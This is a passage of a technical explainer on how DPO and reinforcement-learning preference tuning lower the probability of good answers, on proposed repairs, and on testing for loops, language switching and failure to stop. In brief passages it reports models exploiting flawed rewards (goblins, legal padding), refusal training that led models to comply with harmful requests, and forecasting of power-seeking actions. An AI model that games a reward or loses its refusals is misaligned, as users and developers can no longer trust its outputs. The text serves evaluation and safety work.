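The entropy of these models rose sharply before they collapsed, the opposite of what happens in squeezing. Training may have caused this by lowering the probability of tokens that were originally likely, such as those in a good search query.

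Deng and colleagues then added a penalty for updates that lower the probability of responses with average or better rewards. In the 3-billion-parameter chat model, training without the penalty collapsed at about step 200. A weak penalty delayed the collapse to about step 220, and a stronger one prevented it. Accuracy over seven question-answering tests reached 44.1% with the penalty, compared with 33.6% for the best version of standard GRPO before its collapse. This supports lost probability as the cause, but the penalty also limits how far each update can move the model, which could itself stabilise training. PPO was comparatively stable on the same kind of task, so not all reinforcement learning fails this way.

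### Loss, reward or penalty

DPO's loss allows the probabilities of both responses to fall together. It also sums over tokens, which lets DPO exploit differences in length. The collapse onto a single token comes from losses that compare only the two responses, but so far the evidence comes from losses that push much harder than ordinary DPO.

Goblins and legal padding appeared when the reward was flawed, and language mixing appeared when the reward didn't account for language. DPO only partly protects against such flaws. A judge who likes goblins will still mark the goblin answer as chosen, but DPO's fixed pairs contain a limited number of goblins, while reinforcement learning can reward every new one the model writes.

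DPO and reinforcement learning both push down whole answers that are only partly bad, so the tokens those answers share with good ones also lose probability. This failure is the least likely to disappear when a developer replaces DPO with reinforcement learning.

Failures to stop could have the same cause, because correct and wrong answers in GRPO normally end with the same end-of-turn token, as do the two answers in a DPO pair. A reward that penalises answers for running on would counteract this, but none of these experiments measured how often the models failed to stop.

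## Changes to the loss and the data, and what they cost

Developers who want to keep DPO's simplicity can repair it by changing the loss, usually to penalize drops in the chosen response's probability, or by changing the preference pairs. Most papers that propose such repairs show that the chosen response keeps more of its probability, but this improvement and better answers often don't occur together.

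### Anchoring the chosen response

The simplest repair adds an SFT term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

Pang and colleagues used such a term in 2024 to train models on reasoning problems, and Meta's Llama 3 team adopted it in the same year. It pulls the chosen response up with strength $\alpha$, however probable that response already is. DPO-Positive, the penalty proposed in *Smaug*, acts only when the chosen response has become less probable than it was under the reference model:

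$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l - \lambda \max(0, -\Delta_w))\big)$$

With $\lambda = 5$, the log-probability of the rejected response must fall by six nats to offset each nat that the chosen response's log-probability falls below its starting level, compared with one nat under plain DPO.

With the SFT term, the chosen responses in the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues gained probability, as intended, instead of losing it. The effect on answer quality is less encouraging. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) trained three models on UltraFeedback for one pass with each method. The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed in brackets by the average change, in points, on seven tests of knowledge and common sense.

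| Training | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 23.7% (−2.8) | 21.7% (−3.3) | 9.0% (−1.6) |
| DPO with SFT term | 20.1% (+3.9) | 4.1% (+0.5) | 2.7% (−4.9) |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2% (+0.8) | 15.9% (+1.4) | 4.4% (+1.3) |

Plain DPO produced the best answers in all three models, but the anchored versions did better on the tests in five of six comparisons. With DPO-Positive, win rates stayed at their starting values or fell below them, so it seems to have prevented much of the learning as well as the damage.

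With the SFT term, Llama's win rate fell surprisingly far, from 18.8% to 4.1%, and the model ranked the chosen response above the rejected one in only 38% of UltraFeedback pairs, which is worse than guessing. UltraFeedback's answers come from many different models, so imitating them may have made a good chat model worse, but that doesn't easily explain why OLMo, a weak one, also declined. The weight on the SFT term may instead have been too high. The win rate doesn't distinguish dull answers from ones that degenerated into loops. These results also deserve some caution because they were baselines in a paper that proposes a rival method.

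### Pushing less on the rejected response

A second group of methods leaves the chosen response alone and weakens the push on the rejected one. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor $f$ slightly below 1:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - f\,\Delta_l)\big)$$

In the exact condition that Razin and colleagues derived for a single pair, $f$ then multiplies the overlap between the two responses, the term that can lower the chosen response's probability. Yang and colleagues found that this overlap was positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs in a Llama 3-8B model, so pushing the rejected response down less should usually help the chosen one.

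The factor also removes a freedom in DPO's loss, which doesn't change when both responses lose the same amount. Suppose that training first lowers the rejected response by 18 nats and then lowers both responses by a further 10. At $\beta = 0.1$, the losses are:

| Loss | After the first change | After the shared fall |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| DPO-Positive, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.153 | 3.240 |
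| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.95$ | 0.166 | 0.174 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 1.05$ | 0.141 | 0.134 |

With $f = 0.95$, a fall in the probability of both answers raises the loss slightly, far less than in DPO-Positive. With $f = 1.05$, the same fall lowers the loss, so training encourages it. When Yang and colleagues tried $f = 1.05$ on Llama 3-8B, the model soon wrote unreadable text. This is rare direct evidence linking the fall to degenerate output, but it comes from a single run, and they give no count of unreadable outputs. The run also used a loss that favours the fall, whereas ordinary DPO only permits it.

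The main DPO-Shift experiments trained Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B on UltraFeedback for one pass. Smaller values of the factor $f$ kept the chosen responses more probable, but the model ranked them above the rejected ones less often. At $f = 0.95$, ranking accuracy barely fell. Perplexity on unseen chosen responses, which is lower when a model assigns them higher probability, was 4.5 after DPO-Shift and 19.0 after DPO. The difference is roughly 1.4 nats per token, or more than 400 nats over a 300-token answer.

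The difference in quality was much smaller. On MT-Bench, where an AI judge scores answers out of 10, Llama scored 6.44 with $f = 0.95$ and 6.51 with DPO, and Qwen scored 6.88 with both. A factor of 0.5 preserved the most probability and gave the lowest DPO-Shift score for both models. Yang and colleagues tried 16 settings on each model, including some where the factor changed during training. Ten of the 32 results beat DPO, which is not much more than one would expect from picking among noisy scores.

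Yang and colleagues also report that a judge usually preferred DPO-Shift's answers when the factor was close to 1. But the judge saw the dataset's chosen response and rated answers partly on their similarity to it, which favours any method that keeps that response probable. They also remark that DPO's answers were longer and less meaningful, but they didn't measure length or meaningfulness.

*ACPO*, a version for models that handle images and text, sets the factor separately as training proceeds. With $r = \beta\Delta$ as the implied reward, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, use

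$$\hat\alpha = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{r_w - \delta\,(|y_w| + |y_l|)}{r_l},\; 0,\; 1\right)$$

in place of $f$, with $\delta = 0.1$. The product of $\delta$ and the combined length is a target for the margin. Once the margin exceeds it, the factor shrinks and the push on the rejected response weakens. If two answers have 200 tokens between them, the target is 20. With $r_w = 10$ and $r_l = -20$, the factor is 0.5.

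For long answers, this relaxation seems to come too late. The factor stays at its upper limit until the margin reaches 20, when DPO's own fading weight is already about two billionths. Huang and colleagues set that limit at 0.95 in practice, the same value as in their DPO-Shift baseline. Any advantage over that baseline should therefore come from short answers, or from pairs whose rejected response has become more probable than under the reference model, where the factor usually drops to its lower limit of 0.3.

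They trained InternVL3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 320,000 private preference pairs. In the 14B model, the chosen responses' implied reward ended near +10, compared with about +2 under DPO. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's +2 means the average chosen response was about 20 nats more probable than at the start. Its probability had peaked early and then declined, which counts as likelihood displacement, but the paper's term, "collapse", is too strong.

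The quality results are better than DPO-Shift's on text. POPE tests whether a model invents objects that are not in a picture.

| Training | POPE score, 14B | POPE score, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| DPO | 86.9 | 86.9 |
| DPO-Shift | 89.0 | 86.9 |
| ACPO | 89.2 | 89.3 |

In the larger model, a constant factor produced nearly all of the improvement. Huang and colleagues also found better compliance with formatting instructions, with a score of 0.57 against 0.50 for DPO. These tests check for false content and disobeyed instructions. They would catch some malformed answers, but they don't measure how often a model loops or fails to stop.

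### Changing the measure of distance

DPO inherits its form from the KL penalty in the RLHF objective, and a different penalty gives a different loss. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, measure distance from the reference model by averaging $f(\rho)$, where $f$ is now a function and $\rho$ is the ratio between an answer's new and old probability. The same derivation that produces DPO then gives

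$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta f'(\rho_w) - \beta f'(\rho_l)\big)$$

For the KL divergence, $f(\rho) = \rho \log \rho$, and the result is the ordinary DPO loss.

They prove that this loss would be the same if the penalty covered only the answers in the dataset. Under that partial penalty, a model can move probability to unseen answers without being penalized. If some unseen answer scores at least as well as those in the data, the best solution pushes the answers in the data down at least to the ratio where $f$ is lowest. For KL, that ratio is $1/e$, so every answer in the data loses at least 63% of its probability. Pipano and colleagues therefore choose $f(\rho) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log \rho)^2$, which is lowest at a ratio of 1, and call the method SquaredPO. Its implied reward is $\beta \Delta e^{-\Delta}$, compared with $\beta \Delta$ for DPO.

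The extra exponential makes the loss very sensitive to falling probabilities. Suppose the rejected response's log-probability falls by 5 nats and the chosen one's stays the same. At $\beta = 0.01$, the value used in the experiments, SquaredPO's scaled margin is then 7.4, so the pair has almost no further influence on training. DPO's margin is 0.05, and it would reach 5 only at a gap of 500 nats.

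The new loss still allows both responses to become less likely, and can even favour this. If the chosen response stays level and the rejected one loses 2 nats, the scaled margin is 0.15. If both then lose 3 nats, the margin rises to 6.8. This is consistent with the theory, because Pipano and colleagues prove only that their condition is necessary to prevent displacement. In practice, the protection probably comes from pairs dropping out of training so early, and from the very large loss on any pair whose chosen response falls further than its rejected one.

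One experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and recorded the log-ratio of each of the 92,900 chosen summaries. After one pass, most log-ratios were still below zero under SquaredPO, but without DPO's long tail of extreme falls, and the difference grew with more training. Of the summaries that became less probable in the first pass, 99.6% kept declining through all three later passes under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. The pattern was weaker in a small Qwen model trained on UltraFeedback, where the figures were 35.6% for DPO and 1.6% for SquaredPO.

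GPT-4 compared the tuned models' summaries with those of the untuned model. In the table, χPO is an earlier method that adds a second divergence to the KL penalty.

| Passes over the data | DPO wins | χPO wins | SquaredPO wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

DPO got much worse with further training, as its chosen summaries kept losing probability. SquaredPO avoided the decline but barely improved on the untuned model. After one pass, when the histograms already differed clearly, the two methods scored almost the same on AlpacaEval 2 (29.6% for DPO and 29.2% for SquaredPO) and on MT-Bench (both 7.9).

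Pipano and colleagues note that they used settings chosen for DPO, so tuning might improve SquaredPO. But $\beta = 0.01$ also lets DPO drift unusually far from the reference model. A DPO run with a larger $\beta$ would show whether SquaredPO's stability comes from the new divergence or just from staying closer to the reference model. The win rates also don't show whether DPO's summaries went wrong after four passes through loops, padding or factual errors.

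### A few tokens with large falls

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a single token can account for most of a fall. If the log-probability of one token in a 300-token answer falls by 10 nats, the whole answer becomes 22,000 times less probable, even if the other 299 tokens don't change.

Im and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO. Most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5 nats, but the token that fell furthest in each answer typically lost around 10. They conclude that a small set of outliers accounts for much of the displacement, which would explain how a model can write better while its chosen responses become less probable. The typical minimum is weak evidence for this, because the lowest of several hundred values is always somewhat extreme. The share of the total fall due to these tokens would be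 stronger evidence.

Their remedy adds a penalty on the pair as a whole:

$$\lambda \left(\log \frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w) + \bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right)^2$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. The penalty is zero as long as the sum of $\bar\pi$ for the two answers stays the same, so the chosen answer can gain what the rejected one loses. If both means drop from 0.4 to 0.3, the penalty is $0.083\lambda$. Its gradient is strongest on the least probable tokens, so when the sum has dropped, the penalty mainly raises the probabilities of those tokens. This is gentler than removing tokens from the loss. When Lai and colleagues removed all the tokens that two answers shared, the model's answers became longer and more repetitive.

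The penalty is a practical way to limit drift, but it doesn't conserve probability, because the sum of the two answers' average token probabilities isn't their total probability. Raising a 300-token answer's average from 0.40 to 0.45 makes the whole answer about $10^{15}$ times more probable. Lowering the other answer's average from 0.40 to 0.35 keeps the sum the same but doesn't offset that increase.

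N-DPO combines this penalty with division by length. When Llama was trained with it, the probability of the chosen responses stayed about level. The length-controlled win rates were 25.5% for Mistral, 25.0% for Llama and 9.9% for OLMo, all above DPO's. Average scores on the seven tests changed by −1.0, +3.0 and +0.7 points, respectively. Llama's win rate is 15% higher than DPO's in relative terms, but the abstract gives 20% or more.

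This is the best result among the repairs to the loss, because both probability and quality improved. The same penalty had mixed results when Im and colleagues added it to SimPO. OLMo's win rate rose from 5.2% to 8.7%, but its test scores fell by a further 4 points, and the win rates of the other two models fell slightly.

### Keeping weak pairs out of the gradient

CHES filtering discards pairs that may do more harm than good. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, try to learn from doubtful pairs without computing a preference gradient on them. They call a pair "noisy" if the reference model's log-probabilities for its two answers differ by 3 nats or less. They run DPO on the other pairs, then apply their own method, ComPO, to the noisy ones.

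ComPO makes well over a thousand small random changes $z_i$ to the model's output layer, one at a time. It sets $s_i = 1$ if a change makes the chosen response more probable *and* the rejected one less probable, and $s_i = -1$ otherwise. The update then moves in the direction

$$\sum_i s_i z_i$$

after dropping its smallest entries. A shared fall can't count as a success under this rule. Everything outside the output layer stays fixed, and in Mistral-7B the method changes only about 0.02% of the parameters.

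The changes in probability are tiny. In one trial on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the log-probability of the chosen response rose from −46.761 to −46.728, making it only 3% more probable, and that of the rejected response fell from −47.410 to −47.520. Both changes were in the intended direction, which shows that the update works on the pair it uses. The trial doesn't show that the update reverses the displacement DPO caused elsewhere.

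Quality nevertheless changed noticeably after training on only 100 noisy pairs. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 24.1% with DPO on all pairs, 23.9% with DPO on the clean pairs alone, and 26.2% after ComPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the score fell from 14.4% to 10.5%. The average answer length had also dropped, from 513 to 468, and Chen and colleagues suggest that this benchmark favours long answers. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 rose from 32.6% to 35.8% and Arena-Hard hardly changed.

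Two of their comparisons cast doubt on whether noisy pairs had harmed DPO. Removing those pairs made little difference, and ComPO worked about as well on a Mistral model trained with DPO on every pair (27.0%) as on one trained without the noisy pairs (27.1%). Similar log-probability doesn't reliably indicate similar content, because a short, clumsy answer and a long, fluent one can have the same total. Selecting pairs by CHES might give a different result.

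### Choosing better pairs

Changes to the data leave the loss as it is. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive what DPO would learn from unlimited pairs whose chosen and rejected responses come independently from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

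At $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that is twice as common among chosen responses as among rejected ones gets boosted by a factor of $2^{10}$, or 1,024. The ratio is undefined for an answer that appears in neither distribution. Xu and colleagues identified this gap in coverage.

Pan and colleagues tested which side matters more by grading five answers to each prompt with a reward model and combining them in different ways. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had only been through SFT. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 12.7% before preference training.

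| Chosen | Rejected | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% | 20.9% |
| Best | Second best | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Second best | Worst | 30.9% | 17.4% |
| Second worst | Worst | 25.8% | 15.2% |

On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen response from second worst to best gained 10.7 points, while lowering the rejected response from second best to worst gained 2.9. In a further test with identical chosen responses, a much wider quality gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. These comparisons measure only quality, and two answers of equal quality can differ completely in wording, so the results are consistent with the finding that similar pairs cause displacement.

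Using the model's own answers as some of the rejected responses also helped. The win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% when 10% of the data included them, and to 39.2% with 20%. When the chosen responses were poor, the same change added less than 2 points.

The simplified one-token model explains why on-policy rejected responses should squeeze less. A step against token $i$ lowers its logit by $\eta(1 - p_i)$, and a step against any other token raises it by $\eta p_i$. If the rejected token is sampled from the model, the first happens with probability $p_i$ and the second with probability $1 - p_i$, so the expected change in the logit is zero. Pan and colleagues prove a version of this for whole answers. With fixed chosen responses, freshly sampled rejected ones and a small $\beta$, DPO is approximately SFT on the chosen responses with a KL penalty.

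Their experiment supports this. This form of DPO reached 37.6% on UltraFeedback, and plain SFT on the same chosen responses reached 35.8%. The result eases the concern about displacement, because SFT raises the chosen responses' probability. It also means the rejected responses contributed little, so developers would be generating fresh samples to gain about two points.

Ren's method gets part of the same benefit without fresh samples. It trains on both answers during SFT, with the loss

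$$-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

so that the rejected response is no longer improbable when DPO begins. In the five-token example, E had a probability of 0.01, and pushing it down benefited only the most likely token. If SFT had first raised E to 0.30 and shrunk the others in proportion, the same push would raise all four of the other tokens. The price is that the model first learns to write bad answers and depends on DPO to unlearn them. AI judges preferred the resulting model after four passes of DPO, and Ren is one of the few authors of a repair who looked at degenerate answers at all.

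### When the fall matters

*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Zhengyan Shi and colleagues, 2024) found that making good answers more probable does not always improve performance, contrary to the premise of most of these repairs. Later tests largely support this finding. DPO-Shift with a factor of 0.95 kept the chosen responses far more probable without improving MT-Bench scores. Fixed factors from 0.8 to 0.9 beat DPO for Llama but not for Qwen, and factors of 0.75 or less scored below DPO for both models. The SFT term and DPO-Positive each produced worse answers than plain DPO in every model that Im and colleagues tested. In Yan and colleagues' experiments with Baichuan2, the runs in which the chosen solutions became less probable gave the best mathematics results.

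A fall in the probability of the chosen response can be harmless, partly because the model doesn't need to reproduce that response word for word. An open-ended question has many good answers, and a model can write more of these even as the one in the dataset becomes less likely. If the fall is concentrated on a few tokens, the model may only be phrasing something differently.

The evidence on the other side comes from more specific conditions. One is long training. DPO's summaries went from slightly better than the untuned model's to clearly worse between the first and fourth passes through the data, but this is a correlation that ordinary overfitting could also explain. The evidence is stronger where the lost probability goes to answers of the wrong kind, as when training on pairs of refusals made models comply with harmful requests. It is also stronger where few answers are acceptable,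 as in the search-engine experiments by Deng and colleagues, where penalising falls in the probability of good answers prevented a collapse into nonsense.

For one pass over varied chat data, a moderate fall in the probability of the chosen responses is usually no reason to change the loss, and improving those responses is likely to help more. Changing the loss is easier to justify for repeated passes, for safety training, and for tasks with a narrow range of correct answers. Even in those cases, developers can't yet choose a change by its effect on looping or failure to stop, because the papers that propose these changes mostly report win rates and test scores.

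## How to catch these failures before release

Developers usually judge preference fine-tuning by the training loss, the share of pairs the model ranks correctly, multiple-choice tests and an average win rate. A model can do well on all four and still loop, switch languages or fail to stop.

### Why the usual checks miss them

The loss and the ranking accuracy are both computed on fixed answers rather than on text the model generates. A model in Li and colleagues' experiments could therefore rank answers almost perfectly and still loop when it generated its own. Multiple-choice tests often have the same weakness. The evaluator compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A to D, so the model never has to write a sentence or end an answer.

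Win rates are based on freely generated answers, but rare failures hardly affect them. Suppose a tuned model has a 50% win rate against its predecessor, and then 1% of its answers turn into loops that lose every comparison. The win rate drops to 49.5%. With 800 prompts, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so the drop would go unnoticed. If the judge likes long answers, a little padding in the other 99% can more than offset the drop. A length-controlled win rate removes that advantage, but it is still an average, so rare failures still have little effect on it.

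*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how much average accuracy can overstate reliability. Its benchmark has 544 prompts that people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on repeated tries and across the variants. They solved every family when given four tries, so they were able to do the tasks but did them inconsistently.

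Some gap is inevitable, since a model that is right 97% of the time gets four independent answers all right only 89% of the time. The benchmark also doesn't test preference fine-tuning. It compares finished models on correctness, and Kelly and colleagues kept only seed prompts on which at least one model had already failed. But the same design would suit tests for degenerate output, because a prompt that produces a good answer once may produce a loop on the fifth try.

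### What to record during training

Before training, a developer can score the preference pairs with CHES to find those most likely to lower the chosen response's probability. During training, the developer should plot the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses separately, on held-out pairs, because the margin between them can grow even when both are falling.

A falling curve for the chosen responses is a poor warning sign by itself, because answers can improve while it falls. A large fall in the curves for both chosen and rejected responses, with little change in the gap between them, is more worrying. The added vector had this effect in Li and colleagues' collapsed runs.

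Measuring the model's distance from the reference model requires fresh samples. The developer samples answers from the current model, computes the log-ratio of the current model's probability to the reference's for each answer, and averages the results. This covers text that appears in no preference pair. The distance rises in every successful run, so an increase alone does not indicate failure. It also rises with answer length, so comparisons between runs should use nats per token.

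The average distance from the reference model can miss rare failures. If one answer in 1,000 has moved by 200 nats, it adds only 0.2 nats to the average, so it is worth recording the largest values separately. Even the largest values can miss loops, because once a loop is under way, the reference model also gives a high probability to the next repeat.

The third quantity to track is the token that lost the most log-probability in each answer. Im and colleagues used this measure to explain displacement, not to predict bad output. False alarms are likely because almost every long answer has some extreme token, so a list of the tokens that recur most often is probably more useful than the size of each drop. If the end-of-turn token is near the top of that list, the developer should check the stop rate at once. Nobody seems to have tested using the list this way.

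### What to measure in free answers

These checks need only the model's raw output, including special tokens.

| Measure | What it catches | Typical false alarm | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated n-grams | Loops | Refrains, tables, boilerplate code | Studies have used it to compare models before and after training |
| Compressibility | Loops, including ones with small changes | Structured data | Proposal |
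| Language match | Wrong-language lines, stray words | Quotations, names, translation tasks | Exposed Llama 3's switch to English |
| Stop rate | Missing end-of-turn tokens, endless loops | A length limit too low for hard problems | Run time exposed loops in a banking system |
| Role markers in answers | Self-dialogue | Plays, interviews, questions about chat formats | Proposal |
| Length by prompt type | Padding | Extra text that makes answers more accurate | Used to rank finished models |

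An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens, and the repetition rate is

$$1 - \frac{\text{distinct } n\text{-grams}}{\text{all } n\text{-grams}}$$

A 200-token answer that repeats one 10-token sentence has 197 four-grams, of which only 10 are distinct, so its repetition rate is 95%. If the same loop fills the last 200 tokens of an otherwise unrepetitive 2,000-token answer, the rate for the whole answer is about 9%, which a long but normal answer could reach. Measuring the last 200 tokens separately still gives 95%.

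Compressibility is the size of a text after a program such as gzip has compressed it, divided by its original size. The program replaces repeated passages with short references, so a loop shrinks far more than ordinary prose. The developer doesn't have to choose $n$, but must compare texts of similar length, because very short texts hardly compress.

The stop rate is the share of answers that end with the end-of-turn token before the length limit. Wang, Zou and Min noticed their loops through an even simpler measure, run time. Their system processed banking transactions in batches of 20, and in 75–80% of runs it took 43% to 471% longer than normal. In the logs, the stalls coincided exactly with answers that looped until the token limit. Run time is easy to monitor and can reveal frequent failures, but one loop in 10,000 answers would barely change it.

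A presence penalty can hide the fault by making tokens less likely once they have appeared in the answer. In the same study, a penalty of 1.2 eliminated one of the three kinds of loop but did not work for the other two. A developer who tests with such a penalty on learns how the product behaves but underestimates how readily the model loops without it.

The 99th percentile of answer length and the share of answers at the length limit can reveal rare bursts of extreme verbosity that the median misses. If six of 300 answers run to the limit, the median hardly moves. Borisov and colleagues take the median within each type of prompt, partly to reduce the influence of such bursts. That makes sense for ranking chat models by their usual behavior, but a developer looking for failures wants to find the bursts.

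Borisov and colleagues also randomly resample the prompts 1,000 times to see how much each median depends on the prompts chosen. Developers could do the same with any measure in the table to avoid mistaking noise between two checkpoints for drift.

Someone has to read the answers that any of these detectors flag. Suppose loops occur once in 10,000 answers, and a detector catches every loop but also flags 1% of normal answers. Among 30,000 answers, it flags about 300 normal ones and three loops. Reading some unflagged answers as well shows what the detector misses.

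### Comparing two checkpoints

To determine whether preference fine-tuning caused looping, the developer needs to test both the SFT checkpoint and the preference-tuned one with the same prompts, chat template, decoding settings and length limit. If the SFT model loops in 20 of 10,000 answers and the tuned model in 60, the difference of 40 is about 4.5 times its standard error.

A third model, made by continuing SFT on the chosen responses for as many steps as the preference training took, would strengthen the comparison. If this model loops as often as the preference-tuned one, the cause is probably the extra training or the chosen responses rather than the preference loss. Studies of looping, including Liquid AI's, have compared models before and after preference training, but the extra control is a proposal.

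The test should log the sampling settings that the server actually applied, because checking that the specified settings match isn't enough. Wang, Zou and Min found that FastChat, the software through which they called their model server, was not passing on their sampling settings correctly.

Preference pairs cover a narrow range of inputs, so the test set needs prompts unlike the training data, such as empty messages, pasted tables and unfamiliar tasks. It also needs every language that users write in, and long conversations, in which the model can start repeating its own earlier phrases.

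The test also needs to cover several temperatures, because greedy decoding exposes loops and a high temperature exposes stray foreign words.

### How many answers are enough

If a failure occurs with probability $p$ in each answer, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent answers is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Testers need about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers. A service that gives a million answers a day would produce that failure about 100 times a day.

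If $n$ answers contain no failures, the same formula lets the developer say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. This limit is 1% for 300 answers and 0.01% for 30,000.

The bound is weaker when the developer needs a separate one for each combination of conditions. Ten languages, three conversation lengths and three temperatures make 90 combinations, so 30,000 answers split evenly give about 333 per combination. If none of those 333 fail, the failure rate for that combination could still be as high as 0.9%.

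Comparing two checkpoints' failure rates takes far more samples than finding one failure. Suppose tuning doubles the rate from one in 10,000 answers to two in 10,000. With 30,000 answers from each checkpoint, the expected counts are three and six, and chance could easily produce or reverse a difference that small. An 80% chance of detecting the doubling at the usual 5% significance level requires about 235,000 answers from each checkpoint.

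Testing many different prompts is more likely to reveal rare loops than repeating a few prompts many times. If one prompt in 1,000 causes a loop 10% of the time and the others never do, the overall rate is one in 10,000. A test with 30,000 different prompts, each answered once, has about a 95% chance of finding a loop. A test with 100 prompts, each answered 300 times, has only a 9.5% chance of including a prompt that can cause one.

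### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Repeated sampling is useful for measuring how dangerous individual prompts are. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate for each prompt the probability $p$ that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Most of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest values. They convert each probability to a score,

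$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

and find that among the riskiest prompts this score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it.

In an invented example, a model loops at least 0.1% of the time on the riskiest 1% of prompts, and at least 1% of the time on the riskiest 0.1%. $-\log p$ therefore falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. A straight line in $\psi$ means that $-\log p$ falls by another third for each further tenfold increase in prompts. The model should then loop about 4.6% of the time on the worst prompt in 10,000, and about 13% of the time on the worst in 100,000.

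Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous information and on power-seeking actions. When they used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is accurate enough to decide whether to run a larger test, but too rough to set a precise release threshold. The forecasts also depend on which prompts are in the small test.

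The mathematics of the method is not limited to harmful content, but its use for degenerate output is still a proposal. One obstacle is the computation required. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues avoided repeated sampling by computing the probability of a particular harmful text, but this shortcut is harder to apply to loops because they can take countless forms. Failure to stop is easier to test because a developer can read the probability of the end-of-turn token after each complete answer without generating anything.

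### When the server is at fault

Foreign characters in an English answer can come from a server fault, though they look like the result of bad training. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes such a case at Anthropic. On August 25, 2025, the company deployed a wrong configuration to servers that run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. A performance optimisation then occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users saw Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

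The fault affected Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for about three days and Sonnet 4 until September 2. Customers who used the models through other companies' platforms did not have the problem. This suggests that the cause was not in the models' weights, since a fault there should appear on every platform.

Two other faults made the diagnosis harder. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that one sent requests to servers configured for much longer conversations, affecting 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at the worst hour, on August 31. The other, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, sometimes dropped the most probable one. It appeared and disappeared with unrelated changes, such as whether engineers had switched on debugging tools. The same prompt could therefore work once and fail the next time, so one successful run would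 not have shown that the server was working correctly.

Anthropic's benchmarks did not show the decline that users were reporting. One reason, according to McAllister, is that Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake, so a stray token does not necessarily change the final score. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process and begun running quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

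InfoQ also quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers write for single components. One such check would distinguish serving faults from training faults. When an answer contains an odd character, the developer can feed the text before it into a slow, trusted copy of the same model and read the probability the copy assigns to that character. If the probability is one in a billion, the fault is almost certainly in the server. If it is 5%, the weights produced the character and the developer should look at training.

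The check has to use the first odd token, because after one Thai character, a second is a reasonable prediction. Running the same text through the SFT checkpoint then shows whether that token's probability rose during preference fine-tuning. This procedure is also a proposal, though it uses only ordinary log-probabilities.

Repetition can also come from the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces complaints about its coding tool to three changes in its products, none of which affected customers who called the models directly. One change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive because it no longer had the reasoning behind its earlier actions. Developers can look for such faults by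 running the same conversation with and without the product, and by including long pauses in the test.

### Drift too mild for a threshold

Some changes are harmless in any one answer, so no detector will flag them. OpenAI included "goblin" in its check of verbal tics only because a researcher had noticed the word in a few answers. A developer can find such words without relying on luck by giving two releases the same prompts, counting how many answers contain each word, and ranking the words by how much their frequency changed.

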